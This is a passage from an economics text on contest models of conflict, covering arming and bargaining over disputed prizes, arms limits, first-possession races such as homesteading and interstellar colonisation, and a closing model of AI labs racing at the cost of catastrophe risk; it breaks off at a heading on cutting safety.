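Military spending as a share of national income, the obvious place to look for the paradox outside the laboratory, does not measure its distinctive claim, which is about what each side has after the struggle. If a country has a tenth of its rival's income and the rival spends 2 percent on its armed forces, the country must spend 20 percent to match it. Finding such a pair would not confirm Hirshleifer's model, because two states fighting over an oil field at m = 1 also spend equal amounts if they value it equally, whatever their incomes, and nothing in that contest makes the poorer one catch up. A country with a high share could also be poor partly because it has spent so much on its army.

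Allies show the opposite pattern. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found in the 1960s that the larger members of an alliance bear more than their share of its costs. They argued that one member's forces also protect the others, so a small country can rely on a large ally and spend less. This does not contradict the paradox of power, because allies are not fighting each other for a prize.

Military budgets are hard to interpret because most countries have both allies and rivals. A hostile neighbour gives a small state a reason to spend a large share of its income on its military, while a powerful protector gives it a reason to spend a small share. Comparing spending shares across countries does not separate these effects. Countries whose alliances changed while their rivalries did not would be more informative, although rivals may become bolder when a country loses its protector.

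Droughts avoid some of these problems because neither side causes them. Baik and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Miguel and colleagues, who reported that poor rainfall increased conflict in sub-Saharan Africa. This seems to fit the idea that people with less to lose from fighting will fight more, but the guns-and-grain model can explain the finding only if drought hits one side harder. A bad harvest that hits both sides equally has no effect on arms in the model, just as general technical progress has none. Drought could hit one side harder if, for instance, rebels live by farming and the government lives on mineral exports. The rebels would then give up less by fighting, like the less productive side in the model.

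## Building strength in order to bargain

Two states that claim the same oil field have reason to settle if they dislike risk or if war would burn some of the wells. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that a winner-take-all war can leave the winner with more land than its people can work and the loser with too little land to support its people.

The terms of a settlement depend on the threat point, which is what each state would get if they failed to agree. A state that would do well in a war can refuse a poor offer, so each state has reason to arm before it negotiates, even if both are sure they will never fight.

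### The same field under different rules

Suppose the field is worth 100, m is 1 and a war would destroy 40 percent of the field's value. If the states expect to fight, they compete for the remaining 60. Each buys 15 units of arms, has an even chance of winning and expects a net gain of 15.

Now suppose the two states expect to divide the whole field in proportion to their arms. The prize is 100 again, so each buys 25 units of arms and gains 25 net. Avoiding war saves 40 units of oil, but the states spend half of that on extra arms.

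The states could instead use the split-the-surplus rule, under which each gets what it would expect from war plus half of the 40 that peace saves. A state with a chance p of winning the war then gets 60p + 20. Its arms affect only the 60p term, so it buys 15 units, the same number it would buy for a war.

| How the dispute ends | Arms per state | Oil per state | Net gain per state |
|---|---|---|---|
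| War | 15 | 30 on average | 15 |
| Division in proportion to arms | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Equal split of what peace saves | 15 | 50 | 35 |

Both settlements give each state half the field, but the states spend 20 more on arms under one of them. Under split-the-surplus, the states also arm less when war would be more destructive. If war would destroy 90 percent of the field, each state would buy only 2.5 units of arms.

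Garfinkel and Skaperdas make the same comparison for a prize that the parties produce. If each state has 50 units of resources to divide between guns and grain, it puts 25 into arms when it expects either war or a proportional division, and 18.75 when it expects to split the surplus. The prospect of war does not reduce arming here because a war that destroys 40 percent of the harvest reduces both what a unit of arms can win and the value of the grain a state gives up to make that unit. A proportional settlement therefore leads to more arming than war only when the prize is external.

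Before they arm, both states would prefer splitting the surplus to dividing the oil in proportion to arms, but the stronger state may no longer prefer this once they have armed. A state with three quarters of the arms gets 75 units of oil under proportional division but only 65 under split-the-surplus, so it has reason to argue that shares should match strength.

### Rules that give less weight to threats

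The standard symmetric bargaining rules all give the same result as split-the-surplus when the parties care only about how much oil they get. They give different results when each extra unit of the prize is worth less than the one before. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study two parties that dispute land and get diminishing returns from it.

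They compare split-the-surplus with a rule called equal sacrifice, under which both parties give up the same amount relative to their ideal settlements. Each party's ideal settlement is one that leaves its rival no better off than in a war. A third rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, moves both parties the same fraction of the way from their war payoffs to their ideals.

Identical parties each get half the land under all three rules, but Anbarci and colleagues prove that they arm most under split-the-surplus and least under equal sacrifice. To see how large the difference can be in a simplified case, suppose there are 100 units of land, m is 1, war destroys nothing and each party values its land at ten times the square root of the amount it holds. All the land is then worth 100 to a party, and half is worth 70.7.

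| Rule | Arms per party | Net gain per party |
|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 25 | 45.7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 19.0 | 51.7 |
| Equal sacrifice | 14.4 | 56.3 |

Under split-the-surplus, a party that arms more can claim the full increase in its war payoff. Under equal sacrifice, arming helps a party only by raising its own ideal and lowering its rival's. Each ideal gives one party most of the land, and a party with that much gains or loses little from a small change in its share. Arms therefore change the ideals less than they change the war payoffs.

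Anbarci and colleagues use this result to defend norms against threats. If such norms make settlements less sensitive to military strength, rivals have less reason to build it. A norm can therefore be useful even if it looks hypocritical when everybody arms. Japan's constitution, for instance, renounces the threat of force, although Japan has had self-defence forces since the 1950s.

The difficulty is that both parties must still follow the norm when they negotiate. If both expect equal sacrifice, each buys 14.4 units of arms. A party that secretly planned to insist on split-the-surplus instead, and could get its way, would buy about 21 units and raise its net gain from 56.3 to 58.4. Anbarci and colleagues take the rule as given, so their model does not explain why armed rivals would keep to it.

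Their proof also covers only identical parties. In their simulations, equal sacrifice remained better for both sides unless the two were very different, in which case there might be no rule that both preferred. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the comparison to parties that can also trade. If the gains from trade are large, either equal sacrifice or split-the-surplus can support peace without arms. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains over war, always leads to some arming.

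The range of things the parties negotiate over also affects how much they arm. Skaperdas and Syropoulos, in *Insecure Property and the Efficiency of Exchange*, compare a settlement that only divides disputed land with one that also allows the parties to trade afterwards. When the parties expect to trade, they arm more because a stronger bargaining position gets them a better share of everything they produce. Identical parties have nothing to gain from trading with each other, so they are better off settling only the land and avoiding the extra arms. But if one party has plenty of land and the other plenty of labour, the gains from trade can outweigh the extra arms.

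### When settlement takes more arms than war

In the examples so far, war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, however well armed the two sides are. In *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, Chang and Luo assume instead that larger arsenals do more damage. In their symmetric model, both sides always arm more when they expect to settle than when they expect to fight.

Suppose that in a war over the oil field, each unit of arms would destroy one unit of oil. A state that expects to fight buys only 12.5 units, because every extra unit reduces the prize it hopes to win. If the states instead expect to settle and split the oil saved by avoiding war, the damage an extra unit would do still reduces what its owner could expect from fighting, but it also increases the amount saved, and the owner gets half of that increase. These two effects cancel for evenly matched states, so the prospect of damage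 does less to discourage them from arming. Each buys 16.7 units and has a net gain of 33.3, compared with 25 when both expect to fight.

In this case, both states still do better by settling, despite the extra arms. Chang and Luo point out that war can be better if the extra arms cost more than the war would destroy. This requires damage to rise steeply with the size of the forces. Suppose the forces of a state with 14 units of arms would destroy 2 units of oil, and each increase of a fifth in its arms would multiply that damage by about six. States that expect war then stop at 14 units of arms and gain 34 each, while states that expect to settle buy 17.2 units each and gain 32.8.

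This explains war only if the states cannot change their minds after arming. If they each bought 14 units for a war and then settled, they would gain 36 each, so both would want to settle. Chang and Luo avoid the problem by having the parties decide at the same time how much to arm and whether to fight. Real governments can usually keep negotiating after arming.

Chang and Luo also summarise a 2014 experiment by Smith and colleagues, which varied the cost of weapons and whether damage depended on them. Subjects fought least often when weapons were cheap and damage increased with arms, and most often when weapons were cheap and damage did not depend on arms. In Chang and Luo's model, costly settlements can lead to war only when damage increases with arms, so these results make it doubtful that costly settlements are a common cause of fighting.

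Their result on arming also has limits. If arms also protect their owner, both sides arm more for a settlement only when arms harm the rival more than they protect the owner. If one side's arms are more effective than the other's, the result may not hold.

### Fighting to avoid future arming

Economists have often explained war by private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does and has reason to exaggerate both, so they may fail to agree on terms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argued in 2000 that war can occur even when both sides know everything relevant. A settlement divides today's oil, but the states must arm again before they divide tomorrow's, whereas a victory may remove the rival for good.

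Suppose the oil field lasts two years and yields 100 each year. The states value both years equally and cannot make a binding agreement about next year's arms. If they fight this year, the loser is eliminated and the winner takes the oil in both years, but the war destroys 10 percent of each year's yield.

Once the states have armed equally, each expects 90 units of oil from a war. If they settle by splitting the surplus, each gets 50 this year and another 50 next year, but has to spend 22.5 on arms before the second split, so the settlement is worth 77.5. Both therefore prefer to fight. If the war would destroy 40 percent of the oil, fighting would be worth 60 and settling 85, so both would prefer to settle.

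The dividing line in this case is 20 percent destruction. In general, with δ again measuring how much the parties value the future, they prefer war when the fraction of the oil that survives it is above

(1 + δ) / (1 + δ + δm/2)

A higher δ lowers this threshold, so parties that care more about the future will accept a more destructive war. A higher m has the same effect, because arming next year then takes more resources.

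In a familiar argument about repeated dealings, people who care about the future cooperate now because they fear retaliation later. The chance to eliminate a rival reverses this argument, because an eliminated rival cannot retaliate. But war leaves both states worse off than if they could commit to settling in both years. With two years of oil at stake, each state buys 45 units of arms before fighting and expects a net gain of 45. With such a commitment, each would gain 55.

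The argument is weaker if the loser can recover. Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that the loser is eliminated to keep the mathematics simple, and say that in a more general model the loser would only need to be much weaker afterwards. Michael McBride and Skaperdas studied a version in which a party may have to win several battles to eliminate its rival. But if a beaten state can rearm within a few years, the winner must still spend money on arms after fighting the war.

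### When the stronger side prefers to fight

Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments*, give another reason to fight that applies when one side is much stronger. They distinguish up-front investments, such as military equipment or a union's strike fund, from spending on the fight itself. A party makes the up-front investments before it knows how the dispute will end, so a settlement saves only the spending on the fight.

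Suppose the prize is 100 and a party's effort is its spending on the fight multiplied by the square root of its earlier investment. Each unit of the stronger side's effort counts as much as three units of the weaker side's. The table lists the stronger side's figure first.

| | If they expect to settle | If they expect to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier investment | 9.4 and 9.4 | 8.1 and 0.9 |
| Spending on the fight | 0 and 0 | 9 and 9 |
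| Expected share of the prize | 75 and 25 | 90 and 10 |
| Net gain | 65.6 and 15.6 | 72.9 and 0.1 |

If the weaker side expects to negotiate, it invests as much as its rival, because this improves its terms and it will never have to fight. If it expects to fight and probably lose, it invests very little. The stronger side then invests slightly less itself and gets a larger expected share. In this example, it prefers to fight once its advantage is above about 2.3 to 1.

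Schaller and Skaperdas say their explanation does not depend on long-term commitment problems, but it does require the stronger side to commit to fighting. Once the two sides have invested 8.1 and 0.9, they could divide the prize 90 to 10 and save 9 each. If the weaker side expected this division, it would invest more, and the stronger side would lose much of its advantage. The stronger side therefore gains only if the weaker side believes it will refuse to negotiate later, even though negotiating would then be better for the stronger side.

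Their historical evidence is that every foreign war the United States has fought since it invaded Grenada in 1983 has been against a much weaker opponent. This would be more persuasive if they had counted the disputes that the United States settled with equally weak opponents. They also summarise three experiments on unequal power. In one, greater inequality did not increase conflict. In another, it increased conflict, but by less than theory predicted. In the third, it increased conflict only when subjects had to bargain over the division themselves. None of the three tested the effect of earlier investments.

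### When to agree on the division

Suppose the oil will not be accessible for ten years, and the two states agree today to divide it in proportion to the arms they hold when it becomes accessible. The agreement may prevent a war, but both states now also know exactly when having more arms will get them more oil. In the example with a field worth 100, each will have bought 25 units of arms by that date.

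If they instead agree today to split the field equally, extra arms no longer increase either state's share as long as both keep the agreement. Without a court to enforce it, they may need some arms to protect the agreement, though perhaps not many. Suppose again that war would destroy 40 percent of the field, and that each state keeps 1 unit of arms. A state planning an attack would do best to build up to 6.7 units. It would then expect a net gain of 45.5 from the war, less than the 49 it gets by keeping the agreement.

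But the state that builds up can demand new terms instead of attacking. With 6.7 units of arms against 1, it expects 52.3 units of oil from a war, more than the 50 it gets under the agreement, so its threat of war is credible. If the new talks split the surplus, it gets 72.3 units of oil, for a net gain of 65.5. Even when an agreement leaves neither state with a reason to attack, one may still gain by arming and renegotiating. The other state can make the build-up unprofitable only by refusing to offer much more than the 52.3 its rival could expect from war.

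A fixed division is also harder to agree on when one party expects to become stronger. Suppose both states expect that by the time the oil is accessible, each unit of the first state's arms will be as effective as three of the second's. If they wait and then split the surplus, each will buy 11.25 units of arms, and their net gains will be 53.75 and 23.75. The first state will therefore reject an equal division today. But any fixed division that gives it between 53.75 and 76.25 would leave both states better off than waiting, provided they keep to it and don't arm.

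The two states still have to choose a point in that range, and their choice may depend on forecasts of each state's strength. A state could start a weapons programme before the talks so that it seems more likely to be strong later. An early agreement would then move some of the spending to before the signing.

### Limits on arms

The states could also limit their arms directly and leave the division open. The table shows the results of different caps if the states later divide a field worth 100 in proportion to their arms.

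| Cap on each state's arms | Net gain if both comply | Net gain for a state that alone breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 30.6 |
| 10 | 40 | 46.8 |
| 1 | 49 | 81 |

A tighter cap saves more but is also more tempting to break. A state gains almost nothing by cheating on a cap of 20, but under a cap of 1 it can take nine tenths of the field by secretly building 9 units. Tight limits therefore need much better monitoring than loose ones.

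Che and Gale found that a spending cap in an all-pay auction can raise total spending even when everybody complies, because the party with the higher valuation can no longer outbid its rival.

Under the ratio form with m = 1, a cap on spending may not reduce the total loss even when it reduces spending. If one party values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, they spend 22.2 and 11.1 without a cap. With a cap of 15, the first spends 15 and the second raises its spending to 12.4. Total spending falls from 33.3 to 27.4, but the second party now wins 45 percent of the time instead of 33 percent, and each time it wins, 50 in value is lost. If the total loss includes both spending and this expected loss of value, it is 50 with or without the cap. It falls only when the cap is below 12.5, low enough to restrict both parties.

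States can also respond to a limit on one kind of weapon by spending more on another. Suppose the two oil-field states ban tanks, and the best substitute gives half as much strength for the same money. Each state still spends 25, because only relative strength matters under the ratio form. Both end up with weaker forces, and they divide the oil as before.

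## Prizes far larger than present resources

In the oil-field example, each state could afford all the arms it wanted. But a resource that becomes available only in the future may be worth many times what the rivals own today, in which case neither can spend as much on the contest as it would like.

### When both sides run out of money

*Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* presents a version of a model by Charles Anderton and John Carter, in which two nations with limited resources dispute an external prize. If m is 1 and neither nation's resources limit its spending, each spends a quarter of the prize. The table shows the results for endowments of 60 and 40. The last column adds each side's average winnings to what it did not spend.

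| Prize | Arms | Shares of the prize | Total spending as part of the prize | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 and 30 | 50% and 50% | 50% | 90 and 70 |
| 200 | 49.4 and 40 | 55% and 45% | 45% | 121 and 89 |
| 1,000 | 60 and 40 | 60% and 40% | 10% | 600 and 400 |

The poorer side runs out of money when the prize reaches 160. Beyond that point the richer side's best reply to 40 units of arms is √(40V) − 40, which reaches 60 when the prize is 250. (The lecture notes put this second threshold at four times the richer side's endowment, or 240, but with a prize of 245 the richer side would still stop at 59.)

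The richer side starts with 1.5 times its rival's wealth. A prize of 160 reduces this ratio to 1.25, but larger prizes raise it again, and it returns to 1.5 for prizes of 250 or more. Both sides then devote all their resources to fighting, so the poorer side can't devote a larger share than the richer side, and the paradox of power disappears. In the guns-and-grain model, the richer side always keeps some resources out of the fighting, because otherwise there would be no harvest to take.

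If the prize were a million, the two sides would still spend only 100 between them, which is everything they own but a hundredth of one percent of the prize. An uncertain prize can have the same effect. For risk-neutral parties, a one in forty chance that a prize of 10,000 exists is worth the same as a certain 250, which is enough to make both spend all they have. There is then a 39 in 40 chance that the prize doesn't exist and both are left with nothing.

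When both sides spend everything, their shares of the prize match their endowments only if the decisiveness parameter m is 1. With endowments of 60 and 40, the richer side gets 77 percent at m = 3. In an all-pay auction for a prize of 1,000, the richer side can guarantee a win by spending just over 40, which is all the poorer side has, so the poorer side has little reason to try. In equilibrium the poorer side spends nothing 96 percent of the time, and total spending averages about 40, compared with 100 when both sides spend everything. A very decisive race for a vast prize can therefore use up less present wealth than a moderately decisive one, though the poorer side ends up with almost none of the prize.

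A very large prize also makes it harder to agree on a division beforehand. At m = 1 and with a prize of 1,000, both sides would prefer a binding agreement to a race if the agreement gave the richer side between 54 and 64 percent of the prize. With a prize of a million, the range narrows to between 59.994 and 60.004 percent. The resources a race would use up are then so small relative to the prize that even a tiny disagreement about how much each side would win can prevent a deal.

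### Borrowing, consumption and growth

With a prize of 1,000 and both endowments spent, one more unit of arms would win the poorer side 6 units of the prize and the richer side 4. Both would therefore borrow even on very bad terms. If lenders accepted the future prize as security and charged no interest, each side would spend 250 and they would divide the prize equally. The paradox of power would return, but both sides would be worse off. Each would have a net gain of 250, whereas without borrowing the richer side would gain 540 and the poorer side 360.

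Lenders may be unwilling to lend that much, because neither side owns the prize yet and no court could force the winner to repay. They might prefer to lend against what each side already has. If each side could borrow an amount equal to its endowment, they would spend 120 and 80, and their shares would still be 60 and 40 percent.

The need to consume works against the poorer side. Suppose each side must keep 30 units to feed its people. The richer side can then spend 30 on arms and the poorer side only 10, so the poorer side's share of the prize falls from 40 to 25 percent. The shares depend on what the two sides can spare, which is usually more unequal than what they have.

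Growth can undo this result if the prize is far enough in the future. At 5 percent a year for 50 years, endowments of 60 and 40 grow to 688 and 459. A prize of 1,000 is no longer large by comparison, so each side buys 250 units of arms and they split the prize equally. This assumes that the prize doesn't grow too and that both sides can wait until the end to arm. A unit spent on arms today would otherwise grow to 11.5 units in 50 years, so arming early sacrifices a lot of future wealth unless early strength brings a lasting advantage.

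If the prize is still much larger than the two economies when it arrives, the growth rates matter more than the starting endowments. Suppose the richer side grows at 3 percent a year and the poorer at 2 percent. After 70 years they have about 475 and 160, and the richer side gets three quarters of the prize. If the growth rates were swapped, the poorer side would overtake its rival and get 57 percent.

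### How much more is worth

So far we have assumed that a party that gets twice as much of the prize is twice as well off. This may be reasonable for a prize of 100, but it is a strong assumption for a prize a million times larger than anything the party has owned.

When two equal parties divide a prize at m = 1 and can afford whatever they want to spend, each spends V/4 if value is linear, as in the oil-field case. Effort therefore rises in proportion to the prize.

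If value is logarithmic, each doubling of what a party receives is worth the same amount to it. Each party then maximises

a × ln(p1 × V) − F1 = a × ln(p1) + a × ln(V) − F1

where a measures how much effort the party would give for a proportional gain. The size of the prize appears only in a × ln(V), which no amount of effort can change. A 1 percent increase in effort raises the party's share from 50 to about 50.25 percent, a proportional gain of 0.5 percent that is worth a/200 whatever the prize. Setting this equal to the cost, F/100, gives F = a/2. If a is 20, each party spends 10 on a prize of 100, and 10 on a prize of 100 billion.

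Effort is exactly constant only if the parties own nothing else. If each already has 100 and values the prize by how much it adds to that, effort at a = 20 is 3.3 for a prize of 100, 8.3 for a prize of 1,000 and just under 10 for a prize of 100,000. Once the prize is much larger than what the parties own, increasing it further has almost no effect on effort.

A form of the paradox of power also still holds if value is logarithmic. Suppose each party cares equally about the logarithm of what it keeps for present use and the logarithm of what it gets from the prize. With endowments of 60 and 40, the richer side spends 18.3 and the poorer side 14.4, or 31 and 36 percent of their endowments. The richer side gets 56 percent of the prize, less than its 60 percent share of the endowments. These figures are the same for a prize of any size. Neither side spends everything, because having nothing left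 to live on would be intolerable. So whether a vast prize consumes all present wealth depends on how the parties value it, as well as on its size.

In a winner-take-all contest, a larger prize increases effort even if the parties value resources logarithmically, because each party may get none of it. But effort rises slowly. If each party owns 100 and we ignore the effect of its spending on that wealth, raising the prize from 10,000 to 10 million multiplies effort by only about 2.5.

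A party that wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with something, such as happy lives or copies of itself, values resources linearly, because a second galaxy can hold as many as the first. People who want wealth for their own use probably value it in a way closer to logarithmic. When the two kinds of party compete, the linear one gets most of the prize. Suppose the richer side has 60 and values a prize of 1,000 linearly, while the poorer side has 40 and values the prize logarithmically with a = 20. The richer side spends all 60, the poorer side spends only 15.8, and the prize is divided 79 to 21.

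They also have much more room for a deal than two linear parties would. The poorer side would accept a guaranteed 9.5 percent of the prize instead of competing for it, and the richer side would accept anything above 73 percent. Again, it is difficult to guarantee a division of something that nobody holds yet.

### Claiming too early

Rivals can also compete to arrive first. Under a rule of first possession, an unowned resource belongs to whoever takes control of it first, so each claimant has reason to act a little before the others. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, model how much value this haste wastes.

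In a simple example, a piece of land would yield 1 a year if somebody farmed it now. The yield grows by 3 percent a year, the interest rate is 5 percent, and it costs 100 to clear and fence the land, after which the owner keeps it forever. Someone with no rivals would wait about 54 years, until the annual yield reached 5 and equalled the interest saved by delaying the expense for a year. The claim would then be worth 250, and the profit of 150 is worth about 10 today.

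With many identical rivals, nobody can wait that long without losing the land. Anyone who planned to claim it in year 54 would lose it to someone who planned to claim it in year 53, who would in turn lose it to someone in year 52. The date keeps moving earlier until the claim is worth no more than it costs. That happens when the yield reaches 2, because at an interest rate of 5 percent, a yield of 2 growing at 3 percent is worth 100, the cost of the claim. Someone therefore claims the land after 23 years, about 30 years too soon, and makes no profit.

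In general, if r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate of the yield, the claim comes too early by

ln(r/(r − g))/g

years. The cost of the claim and the initial yield do not appear in the formula, so a more valuable resource brings both dates forward by the same amount. Growth matters far more. If the yield grew by 4.5 percent a year instead of 3, the claim would come 51 years too early. Resources that are worth little now but are expected to become very valuable are therefore especially prone to this kind of waste.

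Claimants waste less when their costs differ. If one person could clear the land for 80 while everyone else needed 100, that person would claim it just before year 23 and keep a profit of almost 20. Lueck and Miceli add that if everyone knows each other's costs, there may be no race, because only the person with the lowest costs expects to gain by entering. But claimants can spend money to lower their costs, and if they can all buy the best technology, their costs become equal again and the profit disappears.

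All of this assumes that the first claimant gets the whole resource permanently. If claimants own only what they remove, as with wild bison or crude oil, they compete by taking as much as possible before the others do. The waste then comes from damage to the resource as well as from the timing.

### Homesteads in the American West

The best-known test case is the Homestead Act of 1862, which, with later laws, transferred 270 million acres of US public land to private owners. As Allen and Leonard (2024) explain in *Late Homesteading*, a settler could get a plot by being the first to register for it, living on it for five years, building a house and improving the land. Most public land was also for sale at a minimum of $1.25 an acre, again to whoever registered first. The price did not end the race for good land, because a buyer who expected to pay $1.25 an acre for land worth $3 an acre still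 stood to gain $1.75 an acre by registering first.

Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, made homesteading a leading example of the waste caused by rushing to claim resources. Free land drew settlers to the frontier before farming there was worthwhile, and the years of hardship used up much of what the land was worth. Lueck and Miceli list the article among studies that criticise first possession for causing wasteful races. The five-year residence rule made rushing more wasteful because settlers couldn't just register a claim and go home until crop prices rose.

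Some of the clearest evidence comes from Oklahoma, where the government opened large areas at a set time and settlers raced to claim plots. Using records of over 73,000 claims, Allen and Leonard (2019), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, found that settlers raced faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper. The theory predicts this if they were spending part of the land's value on speed, but the finding doesn't establish that they spent all of it.

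The total waste also depends on how many people raced and got nothing. *How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings?* (2020) uses land records and census data to show that historical accounts greatly exaggerate the number of participants. The government could also have avoided the race by holding a lottery, as it did in one case for other land in the territory. *The Costs of Free Land* (Bohanon and Coelho, 1998) compares the rushes with that lottery, in which a fast horse gave no advantage.

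Allen (1991), in *Homesteading and Property Rights*, defended the government's policy of continuing to give land to whoever came first. Allen argued that auctions are attractive when the seller can protect the buyer's title, but that on a disputed frontier buyers would have bid little for land the government might not be able to hold. Thousands of settlers living on the land helped the government hold it. Lueck and Miceli also count Allen among those who think the races themselves wasted little.

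Allen and Leonard extended this argument to the period after 1895, when settlers made 63 percent of the 1.27 million homestead claims in their data. By then no rival army threatened the West, but the government had taken much of the land from Native American tribes on doubtful legal grounds, and the tribes might win it back in court. Once settlers occupied it, a court ruling for a tribe could in practice award only money. Allen and Leonard found that late homesteading occurred mainly where the threat of legal challenges was greatest. Their book *Why the Rush?* (Allen and Leonard, 2026) presents homesteading in general as a way to establish sovereignty without military force.

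On this account there were two contests, one among settlers for individual plots and one between the United States and others with a claim to the same territory. The settlers' losses from arriving too early were waste in the contest among themselves, but they gave the government useful fighting effort that it didn't have to pay for. The tribes already lived on much of the land, so it was not the unowned resource that the model assumes, and a calculation of what the settlers wasted leaves out the tribes' losses.

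### Burning the cosmic commons

No government exists beyond the solar system that could hold an auction or run a lottery. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what would happen if colonists spread between the stars under first possession, where whoever arrives first at an "oasis", such as a star, owns it. He assumed that nobody can travel faster than light or enforce property rights in places no one has reached. He also assumed that technology has stopped improving, that colonies are free to act on different values, and that colonization has lasted long enough for the fastest colonists to make up the frontier.

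Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards other oases. If it can launch N seeds and one in A survives the journey, it founds N/A new colonies on average. Suppose N/A were 2 at the frontier. Some colonies could then launch a little earlier, or aim a little further, and still found more than one new colony each. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. The process ends only when N/A is 1, so each colony, despite all its growth, founds just one new colony on average.

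In the homestead model, people hurry because they would otherwise lose the land. In Hanson's model, colonists dissipate rent without having to calculate the value of a prize. Some may prefer to stay and build a lasting civilization, but they fall behind, and the frontier is left to those who put everything into speed. Colonists with logarithmic values would not slow the frontier if even a few others cared only about staying ahead.

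Hanson also calculated how many resources colonists would spend on tougher seeds. If the risk of destruction is the same on every stretch of the journey and only one seed in a trillion survives, doubling the average distance a seed travels before it is destroyed raises the odds of survival to one in a million. Each tougher seed is then worth a million of the old ones, so colonists would spend up to a million times as much on it.

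Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Colonists at the frontier use resources that support rapid growth and leave those that yield returns too slowly, such as most of a star's light. Those who fall behind still want to catch up, so they soon move on too. Hanson suggested that such a wave might already have passed our part of the galaxy, which would explain why astronomers see so much unused matter and energy. Under his model, astronomers should also find a wall of colonization in the distance, and fewer fast-growth resources nearby than natural processes would produce.

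How much of the universe a race would waste depends largely on what happens to the resources the first wave of colonists leaves behind. Hanson acknowledged that slower colonists with different values might follow and use them. He thought his predictions might survive if the second wave travelled at well under 79 percent of the speed of the first, because it would then have reached less than half the volume. Even then, the race would waste less if the slower colonists eventually used what was left.

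The assumption that nobody enforces property rights matters even more. In an online discussion of the paper, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson considered whether colonists could agree to go slower and punish those who broke the agreement. He called the cheats "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before the official start. Because colonists without property rights already travel as fast as they can sustain, the resources needed to catch a sooner rise roughly exponentially with its lead. Wei Dai suggested in a later exchange that if large regions each kept order internally, the pressure for speed would apply only at their borders and the interiors might remain almost untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said somebody would have to model it. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) again makes the behaviour of future colonists depend on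 how strongly they coordinate.

### Can an early lead last?

*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) studies two groups from the same civilization that start together and try to claim as much of the universe as possible. If each knows what the other is doing, the richer group wins everything. It sends probes of the same mass as its rival's to the same destinations and uses its extra resources to make them faster.

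The winning margin can be tiny. In Sandberg's idealised case, a group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, so the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Suppose two groups build identical fleets, which take a tenth of one group's resources and a fifth of the other's. The richer group's probes travel at 99.5 percent of the speed of light and the poorer group's at 98 percent. Over 200 light years, the richer group's probes arrive only three years earlier, but the group gets every star instead of a share in proportion to its resources, because the contest for each star is like an all-pay auction.

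The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to the most desirable places. The richer group could match this if it knew the targets, so the poorer group has reason to choose them secretly and at random. Dust also limits the poorer group's disadvantage, because hitting a grain at too high a speed destroys a probe. Once both groups are travelling as fast as dust allows, extra resources no longer bring an earlier arrival, and the outcome depends more on whose probes happen to survive.

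Unlike homesteaders, the groups may do better by leaving later. On a journey of a billion light years, a speed increase of one part in a billion is worth a year's wait. If technology is still improving quickly, better probes will overtake those launched today. Sandberg suggests that rational groups might wait until their technology stops improving, at which point the richer group wins. The poorer group therefore has the stronger reason to launch early and in secret.

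A group with fewer resources can also catch up by gathering more before it sets out. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55 percent of the speed of light and would take 361 years to go directly. But if the rival settles nearby stars first and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it has to gather resources for at least 7 years but no more than 40. Sandberg calls the first group's plan a major strategic mistake, because that group could have claimed the nearby stars itself.

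Sandberg expects a race to waste less than Hanson does. A group can gather enough energy for very fast probes from a small neighbourhood, since doubling the radius of the region it harvests gives it eight times the resources. Dust and radiation stop it from using ever more energy for speed, so it spends only a very small part of the resources it can reach. Sandberg's probes can also cross the distances between galaxies in one journey, whereas Hanson's colonists make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to work.

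His model still allows for large losses. Groups at the speed limit might send huge numbers of extra probes, hoping that one arrives first. Settlers who are far apart can't easily coordinate, so bad rules at the start may be impossible to correct later. Sandberg cites an argument that using resources too early, instead of saving them for the far future, could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. If rivals feared losing what they had saved, most of the losses from the race might come from consuming resources too soon, and very little from fuel.

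The expansion of the universe could make a lead permanent. Distant galaxies are moving away so fast that anyone who leaves too late will never get to them, so a group with a large enough head start could settle places its rivals can never reach. Where rivals can reach, a lead lasts only if the owner can keep what it has claimed. Sandberg assumes that it can, because a defender could destroy the resources rather than surrender them, and the invader would then gain nothing. This threat deters an invader who wants the resources but, as he admits, not one with other goals. For example, a rival that mainly wanted to stop the owner from using a star would achieve its aim if the owner destroyed it.

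## AI development races modelled as contests

When companies race to develop advanced AI, their effort is speed, which can harm everybody, whereas two states that arm over an oil field each pay for their own arms. If moving faster makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe would wipe out every company's profits, each company bears only part of the harm its own haste adds.

Suppose two AI labs compete for a market worth 100. Each lab's chance of winning equals its share of their combined speed. The only drawback of speed is that each unit adds 0.01 to a total hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In equilibrium, each lab chooses a speed of 50. If one lab sped up by 1 percent, its better odds would raise its expected winnings by half a percent, but the extra hazard of 0.005 would lower them by half a percent.

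The total hazard is then 1, so the probability of a catastrophe is 63 percent and each lab's expected gain is 18.4. If both had chosen a speed of 1, their odds of winning would still have been even, but the risk of a catastrophe would have been 2 percent and each lab's expected gain would have been 49.

Doubling the value of the oil field doubles what the states spend, but the value of the AI market has no effect on the labs' speed, because a catastrophe destroys the whole prize whatever its size. Safer technology doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the labs respond by going faster. If each unit of speed added half as much hazard, each lab would go twice as fast and the risk would still be 63 percent. A third lab would raise it to 86 percent.

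### Cutting safety to finish first

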